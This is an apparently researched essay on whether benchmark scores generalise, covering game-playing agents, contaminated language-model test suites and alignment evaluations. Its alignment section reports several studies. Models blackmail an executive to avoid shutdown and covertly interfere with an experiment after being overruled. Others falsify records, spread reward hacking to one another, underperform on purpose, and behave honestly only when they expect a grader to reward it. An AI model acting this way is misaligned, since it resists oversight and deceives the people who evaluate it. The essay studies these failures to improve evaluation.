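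Agents sometimes failed even after discovering the rules. In Haunted Inn, an agent learned how to match guests with safe rooms but filled the rooms without planning ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 mini failed to discover the rules. It kept picking dishes by their position on the menu and ignored which ones the king had rejected. Both failures lower the score, but better experiments would fix only the failure to discover the rules.

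### Transfer to other games

In ten of the 20 games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rule stayed the same. Models sometimes learned more slowly in these games than in the ten that repeated exactly, and the changes tended to affect weaker models more. Some of what models learn in a fixed game is therefore tied to that version, as with the agents that memorised a maze. But a new version with the same rule is a held-out level, so these results concern transfer within a game.

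There is less evidence of transfer between games made for people. *lmgame-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that adapts well-known video games for language models, found that training a model on one game helped it play others, which fits the *NitroGen* result on fine-tuning. Training improved later play in both cases, but neither result shows that a finished system could learn a commercial game in the playing time a person needs.

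Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, comes closer to that goal. It combines an earlier game-playing agent with the reasoning abilities of the company's Gemini language model. According to Popular Science, DeepMind says it learns to play three-dimensional games more as people do, including games it wasn't trained on. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this kind of transfer to new titles with realistic graphics. But an agent can act sensibly in a new game for a few minutes without being able to finish it, and Togelius and colleagues think such systems are still far from matching a human player.

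## Language-model test suites rebuilt with fresh questions

Developers test language models mostly on questions rather than games. Two of the best-known broad suites are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks. Their questions are public, so a high score can come from ability or from familiarity with the test. One way to find out which is to write new questions by the same method, check that they are no harder than the originals, and test the same models on both sets.

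### Contamination and tuning

Contamination means that test items are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since language models train on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions with the answers. GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, includes a question about how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends two friends a three-page letter twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the question is changed so that he writes three times a week, the correct answer is 936, but a model that has memorised the original may still answer 624.

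A developer can tune a model towards a benchmark without the test items, by training on similar problems, teaching the answer format or releasing whichever version scores best. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and contamination "benchleaking". Some tuning is routine. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on training language models, notes that benchmark numbers guide every training decision in its course, from the mix of data to the version that ships. Such tuning is developer-side overfitting if the gains do not carry over to other tests.

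Fresh questions detect contamination better than they detect tuning. A model that practised on a million invented arithmetic problems might do just as well on new problems of the same type without improving at anything else. Similarly, CoinRun agents were tested on levels from the same generator as their training levels. New questions of the same type as the old ones are therefore more like held-out levels than held-out games.

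### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The method became well known in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and a program must name the main object in each one. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their programs on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and had crowd workers check them under nearly the same instructions as before.

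Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The program with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the rankings hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

To see why this counts against one kind of overfitting, suppose that three programs, from oldest to newest, scored 70%, 75% and 80% on the old test. The table gives their scores on the new test under three explanations:

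| Old test | Newer programs only fitted the old images better | Tuning inflated every score by 12 points | Recht and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 58% | 57.5% |
| 75% | 58% | 63% | 63.1% |
| 80% | 58% | 68% | 68.6% |

The newer programs' lead grew slightly on the new images. They would have lost that lead if years of tuning had only fitted them better to the old images, so the progress was real. However, the last two columns are almost the same, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that every score was inflated by roughly the same amount.

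The researchers think harder images are the more likely cause. For each photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its category. The main test set matched the original images on this measure as closely as possible, with an average of 73%. When they used the photographs that workers picked most often (93% on average), the programs scored 2 points higher than on the original test. A small change in how people choose correctly labelled photographs can therefore shift accuracy by 14 points, which is more than the drop itself.

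### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, controlled difficulty more tightly. To build GSM1k, they had people write new problems in the style of GSM8k and kept 1,205 that matched it in number of steps and size of answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed also each scored about the same on both sets.

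The most affected models lost about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while scores for the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, barely dropped.

The strong models may have been able to solve the problems anyway, so memorised answers added nothing, or their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that one. The argument is sensible but rests on a single model.

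Even the overfitted models had real ability. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination probably caused only part of the overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned it a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about solution steps, which may have taught it how GSM8k problems work without including the test questions. The Llemma models hardly overfitted, even though their training data contained a few of the test questions.

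### A leaderboard with new questions every day

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million contests on Chatbot Arena and found that a supply of new prompts was not enough to prevent overfitting, even though a test that keeps changing should be harder to overfit. In each contest, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

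Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To find out how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point difference is unsurprising given margins of error of about 20 points each way, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from it.

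Training on Arena data can also raise a model's score, because people often ask similar things. Of the prompts that Singh's team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The team trained three copies of one model, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. It then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of a Llama model:

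| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. Their evidence is thin, because a model can get better at open-ended conversation without getting better at multiple-choice questions. Open-ended prompts from a different group of users would have been a better comparison. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

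### Coding tests in 2026

Coding suites have been replaced quickly. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cited leaked training data and flawed tests as reasons to abandon the suite, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro in its rankings with DeepSWE, a newer suite from the company Datacurve.

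DeepSWE has 113 tasks for public software projects. Epoch AI says its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects. GPT-5.4 scored 56%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. This is good evidence that the model could solve problems it had not seen, although it may have known the surrounding code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further by using private code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, but the suite has only ten tasks.

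Nobody matched the difficulty of the private-code tasks to an older suite, so the low scores on them do not measure overfitting. Small differences between coding scores can also come from the computing resources given to a model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that these resources could change a model's score by more than the few points that often separate the top models.

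By October 2026, five months after DeepSWE appeared, a suite called MaxxBench included altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two recent models on the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, so each kept about four fifths of its score. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder, and there are no human solve rates to check this, as there were for GSM1k.

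There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro had encountered material from Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks that each of the four voices stays within a set range. When Qin's team asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which the task does not mention. The model might have learned typical vocal ranges from music textbooks, so this example alone is not conclusive. But the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

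### Models that recite the test

Qin and colleagues also tested four base models, language models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

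This method recovered 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8k from the ERNIE model. From DeepSeek's base model, it recovered 9% and under 1%. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question as wrong. The ERNIE model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last among the four models. The DeepSeek model's average fell by 1.5 points.

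The new scores underestimate ability because a model gets no credit for a recited question that it could also have solved. On GSM8k, the ERNIE model's score fell from 91% to 17%. But only about 20% of the questions could still earn credit, and the model answered roughly 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the ones it recited. The small difference might mean that memorisation barely helped, or that the model had also memorised questions that the method missed. A set of fresh problems like GSM1k could distinguish these explanations.

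Leading commercial models also seem familiar with public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that they had been trained on some of the old questions, but doesn't show how much their scores benefited.

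### Predicting one suite from another

Someone who cites MMLU as evidence of general ability expects the score to predict results on other tests. Scores on different benchmarks are closely related. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Its method, BenchPress, describes each model with a few numbers and uses them to estimate the missing scores. The errors shrink quickly as more of a model's scores become available. By contrast, a GVGAI agent's results on one game did little to predict its results on another.

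BenchPress can predict a model's score on a benchmark only if it already has other models' scores on that benchmark. It could not have used MMLU and BIG-bench scores from 2022 to forecast results on a coding test that did not yet exist. Benchmark scores also correlate partly because models have improved in general. If newer models do better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them above older ones. Predicting which of two equally advanced models will do better on an unfamiliar test is harder. In the Arena experiment, the copy with the highest MMLU score had the lowest ArenaHard win rate, although the researchers had deliberately trained the three copies to differ.

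Other studies suggest that prediction works best between similar tests:

- *Beyond Scores* (2026) used 41 models' answers on one mathematics benchmark to predict which questions they would get right on another. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method typically rated the first as more likely to be right 77–86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how well models could write out tree-structured expressions and recover them from text. Rankings on this new test agreed strongly with coding benchmarks and least with mathematics benchmarks, but each comparison covered only seven to ten models.
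- *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's rankings of models that answered in Basque. The correlation was above 0.80 for the average of Basque benchmarks, but not statistically significant for the average of English ones.

### Real transfer and rapid absorption

Broad training evidently taught language models methods that work on new questions, at least in familiar subjects such as arithmetic and coding. If the models had only memorised old tests, they could not have solved more than half of the fresh coding problems in DeepSWE, and the strongest models of 2024 would have failed on the fresh arithmetic problems in GSM1k.

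But developers fit their models to public tests faster than evaluators replace them. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and small changes to DeepSWE lowered scores within half a year of its release. This matters most when comparing models. A capable model still looks capable if its score is inflated by 15 points, but that much inflation can easily rank the wrong model first.

Leaked questions do not always do much damage. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added test problems to the training data of small language models and found that further training on fresh data reduced the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. Those models may memorise more from each exposure, but they may also be able to solve more problems without memorised answers.

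Keeping the questions private slows their absorption into training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, publishes its rankings and a few examples but not its test set. But anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to its developer. Zhang's team sent out the GSM1k questions this way, but left some finished problems out of the set so it could later check for a leak.

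## Alignment test suites: good behaviour on known scenarios and on new ones

An alignment test suite measures how often a model misbehaves, usually by deceiving someone, cheating on a task or exceeding its instructions. Evaluators write scenarios that tempt the model to do one of these things, run them many times and count the failures. The best-known scenarios come from Anthropic's 2025 research on *agentic misalignment*. In one of them, a model that handles a fictional company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Five popular models, run 100 times each, blackmailed him to avoid being shut down in 79–96% of runs.

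Failure rates that high are easy to interpret, but a rate is much harder to interpret once a developer has brought it down to zero.

### What a pass can prove

If a model solves a hard puzzle once, and neither luck nor a leaked answer explains it, then the model can solve such puzzles. Similarly, a single test in which a model blackmails someone can show that it is capable of blackmail. But passing any number of tests doesn't show that a model never blackmails anyone, because the next test may include a temptation that the earlier ones lacked.

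Claims of general competence also go beyond what anyone has tested, but they can be true despite some failures. An agent can be a good player even if it loses one game in fifty, but an assistant that sabotages tasks at that rate is not safe.

Alignment tests also have a weakness that capability tests mostly lack. If a model can detect that its honesty is being tested, it can pass by being honest only during the test. Detecting a chess test doesn't help in the same way, because the model still has to play good chess to pass.

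### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
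|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 1% is weak for a popular product. A model that failed in 1% of a million tasks would fail 10,000 times.

Most suites do not have 300 different scenarios. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios, each run 12 times, and the model either always fails a given scenario or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the evaluator has only 25 observations. If the model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%, however many times each scenario is run.

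Real suites fall somewhere in between. A standard approximation from survey statistics is

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference and 1 if it decides everything. With ρ at 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 94 independent ones, and the bound is about 3%.

All these bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the model will face, so an evaluator who has tested the model only on blackmail scenarios has no statistical bound on how often it would commit fraud.

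### Training on scenarios like the test

The obvious way to lower a model's failure rate on a test is to train it on similar scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also improves behaviour in different scenarios. The Anthropic team had concluded that Claude 4 models misbehaved because nearly all their safety training consisted of chat, which had not prepared them to act on their own with tools.

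The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 records in which the model resisted, and trained on those. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

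Another version of the training data added reasons to the example responses. When the model wrote these responses, the researchers gave it extra instructions to consider its ethical obligations, be open about them and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned to reason that way without being told to.

| Training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
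|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of refusing nearly the same temptation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Adding reasons removed most of it.

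But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's held-out automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers audited models trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token sets, so reasons were apparently not enough to make the improvement carry over. Similarly, the harnesses improved mainly on the games their builders had watched, but the consequences are worse here because, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

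Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fits the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

### Good behaviour that carried over

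Training on the advice conversations in the last row of the table did generalise. In these conversations, a person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model helps them think it through. The model is not in that position itself and uses no tools. With a twenty-eighth of the data, this training matched the best result on the three tests, and it also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader audit.

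The quality of the advice mattered more than the format. To make each example, Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on the three tests was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

They also tried teaching principles without example conversations, by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters that behave well. Few of these resembled the tests. Training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents survived later training with rewards. A 19% rate is still far too high, but the drop is evidence of generalisation because no training scenario had shown the model how to handle blackmail.

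Models also improved slightly faster on the three tests when they were trained on more varied data. To vary the data, the researchers added longer instructions, and descriptions of tools the model did not need, to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests.

The team compared many versions of its training data on the three tests, which creates a risk of developer-side overfitting even though the advice contains no test-like scenarios. The broader audit is a useful check, but Anthropic designed it too.

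Training directly against tests can produce improvements that generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or flattery. Each agent tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits over long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours.

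These results may differ from Kutasov's because a method that has to work on several benchmarks is less able to exploit the quirks of one. The held-out tests may also have been closer to the training. For a method against deception, a new deception benchmark is a new version of a known problem, which is more like a held-out level than a held-out game. Kutasov's audit covered other kinds of misbehaviour.

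### New kinds of scenario

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for other failures after blackmail had become rare in Anthropic's newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent works for a laboratory that is about to remove a model's ability to talk about its own inner states. The agent has objected, and its manager has overruled it. In another, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and asks the agent to tidy up the records before investors see them.

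The table shows how many of 20 runs went wrong for some of the models:

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment less often than any other model in the table but falsified the founder's records in nearly every run. Perhaps it tends to do what it is told, which would lead it both to leave the experiment alone and to help with the fraud. Someone who had seen only the first scenario would have badly misjudged the model.

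Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the older blackmail and sabotage tests. On the newer test, it overrode its employer in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. It therefore did not behave well in every run, but we can't tell from these results how much of its good behaviour had carried over, because Lynch et al. did not test the models that came before the new training.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while watching particular models, including Opus 4.5. As with the games designed to mislead GVGAI agents, the results show that weaknesses exist but not that they are common. The low failure rates are also uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in the fraud scenario, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% there.

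Most suites test one agent at a time, so they miss failures that spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the checker had accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

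The habit also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Bad behaviour generalised here from a single example, so a low cheating rate for one agent is poor evidence of how a team will behave.

### Models that recognise the test

A model can also do well on an alignment test because it realises that somebody is grading it. In March 2026, OpenAI tracked this through the training of o3, one of its earlier reasoning models, using the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. During a stage of training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment scenarios, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this in capability tests, so it was not simply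 calling everything an alignment test.

OpenAI found that this recognition changed how often the released o3 misbehaved. The direction is not always towards good behaviour, because a model may guess wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI uses the name "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story. The table compares o3 late in its capabilities training with the version that OpenAI released after safety training:

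| Test | Misbehaviour, before and after | Metagaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 95.2%, 0.7% | 54.9%, 2.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 1.7%, 10.8% | 23.5%, 54.5% |

The first row may show a success for safety training, but OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The second row shows that the same training did not fix everything. In a third test, where the model has to admit that it could not finish a coding task, metagaming barely changed (62.1% before and 58.3% after).

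A model may misbehave even when it suspects a test. In Lynch's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader and watching what it did. Their method works as follows:

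1. Choose two incompatible ways to do something. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. Train one copy of the model on invented articles and papers according to which the grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
3. Train another copy on the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and subtract: grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second.

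If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. As a check, the researchers measured an open model before and after another group trained it to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

In o3, the gap grew over the course of capabilities training. The researchers then replaced the coding styles with a choice between completing a task dishonestly and admitting failure. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it needs the tool. In the other, it faces a penalty unless it falsifies a report. Early in training, the model's honesty depended little on what it believed the grader rewarded, but late in training it depended heavily on that belief.

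Højmark and colleagues showed that ordinary capabilities training can produce a model whose honesty score depends on its beliefs about grading. For such a model, 300 runs without a failure would bound the failure rate only for situations in which it expects a grader to reward honesty. They studied versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training, so their result does not show that the released model was honest only to satisfy a grader.

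### Who counts the failures

A capability test often has a definite answer, but someone has to judge whether an agent cheated, and audits can disagree widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites one earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it, such as by looking up a published solution.

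The three figures come from different samples of models and attempts, so they do not measure one auditor's error. They show that a cheating rate means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used and how cheating was counted. The strictest instructions warning against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but models shifted from searching the web to probing the software that ran the test.

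Nobody can read every transcript, so evaluators often have another language model do it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses such a monitor and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The monitor may also have preferences that bias its judgments. Lynch's team gave language models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. The correct answer was always no. When told that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, five Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62–86% of calls. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the prompt reversed the stated consequence. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' error rates to 7–23%. Judges from other companies made fewer errors, but the transcripts involved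 values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

### Reading Gray Swan's table

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up disk space and deletes a large file that another team is still using.

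| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating is also widespread, at least within this suite. It must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, because cheating every time in 15 and never in the other 10 would give an average of only 60%.

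The table is not precise enough to rank the best models. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model is not clearly worse than Sol or clearly better than Neon. Comparing two models scenario by scenario could be more precise, since all the models were tested on the same scenarios.

An average of 0.8% could also mean either that Astra cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheats very rarely in all of them. The first possibility would matter a great deal to someone whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each of the 11 environments where the scenarios take place, which narrows this down.

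If outcomes depended wholly on the scenario, the bound of about 11% from the earlier calculation would still apply even with a perfect score. It would cover only tasks like the 25, and not, for example, Vaid's teams of agents that copy one another.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on the exact tasks. But the drop from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 could come from a broad improvement in honesty or from training on similar temptations, and a single private suite is not enough to tell which.

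Other tests in the tracker show that a low cheating rate is a narrow measure of safety. Faisal reports that the models ranked differently on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest.

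## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ most in what was new at test time and in how much help the agents had:

| Case | New at test time | What developers could tune on | What helped the agent | What carried over | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | Board games, some already public | Earlier and public games | Exact written rules | Search methods | Knowledge of earlier games |
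| GVGAI planning | Secret games | Public games, plus ranks on a secret validation set | An exact simulator | Planning methods | Skill without an exact simulator |
| GVGAI learning and generated levels | Levels, occasionally games | A few levels, or a level generator | Long practice | Skill on levels from the same generator | Skill on most other designers' levels |
| Atari | Usually nothing, later altered versions | All the games | Separate training for each game | The learning method, often faster retraining | Most agents' skill on altered games |
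| ARC-AGI-3 | Secret games | 25 public games | Memory, sometimes coding tools | GPT-6 Astra's ability to learn rules | Most of the gain from revising harnesses on five games |
| Games made for people | Rebuilt or invented games | Published examples and famous originals | Pauses and notes | Learning over repeated attempts at text games | Older models' skill on most rebuilt games |
| Rebuilt question sets | Fresh questions or photographs | The old public test | Training on the same subjects | Most of the skill, and image programs' rankings | Part of the score |
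| Alignment tests | New scenarios | Known scenarios | Sometimes, clues that it was a test | Training on ethical advice | Training on test-like scenarios alone |

The number of tasks explains little of the difference between these cases. The standard Atari suite has 57 games, but most of the famous agents trained on it could each play only one. Agents trained on thousands of levels of a single game, CoinRun, played new levels almost perfectly.

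The kind of variation matters more. Competence tends to extend about as far as the variation that the agent or its developers encountered during development. The contrast between CoinRun, which varied only the levels, and XLand, which also varied the games, fits this broader pattern.

If something is the same in every task, an agent can depend on it without lowering its scores, so the scores will not show the dependence. Suppose every training and test map in Ferry has the dock in the top right corner. An agent that always steers there will do as well as one that looks for the dock. Adding more maps would distinguish the two agents only if at least one had the dock elsewhere.

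In GVGAI, the simulator was like the dock. YOLOBOT's dependence on it was invisible in the contest results because every secret game came with an exact simulator. The dependence became obvious only when experimenters made the simulator unreliable.

Depending on a shared feature does no harm, and can help, if the feature is also present wherever people want to use the system. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe work by Braylan and Miikkulainen, whose program learned how objects behave in 30 GVGAI games. Reusing what it had learned in one game made its predictions in others more accurate. Michael Genesereth had a more ambitious goal. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, he hoped to use techniques from general game players for the legal analysis of company and government rules. Like GDL descriptions, regulations are written rules, but they are rarely as complete.

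### Testing the pattern

The eight cases differ in too many ways to establish the pattern on their own. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested the pattern on a problem simple enough to control completely. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

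Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, and the model has to predict

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

for a new set of x values after seeing up to 49 solved examples. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, so every possible task is a point on a ten-dimensional sphere. The researchers trained each model on tasks from a cap around one pole, and made the cap wider for some models than for others. They then tested the models on tasks from the whole sphere.

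Models trained on caps that extended less than about 120° from the pole did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, the models did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never trained. When the examples contained noise, the threshold was about 135°.

The number of tasks mattered too. The team trained a further 480 models, varying the width of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many similar tasks could solve new ones from the same cap. Only models trained on many varied tasks could solve tasks from the whole sphere.

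The experiment also shows why a specialist can look better on a suite. Given only a few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for such problems, on tasks inside the cap because they had learned what to expect there. A mathematically optimal predictor for a narrow cap would assign zero probability to every task outside it, so it could never properly learn any of them. Achieving the best possible score on a narrow suite can therefore conflict with generality.

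Training up to the 120° threshold left out very little, though, because a cap that wide covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. The transfer was still real, since the remaining tasks were the ones least like the centre of the training range.

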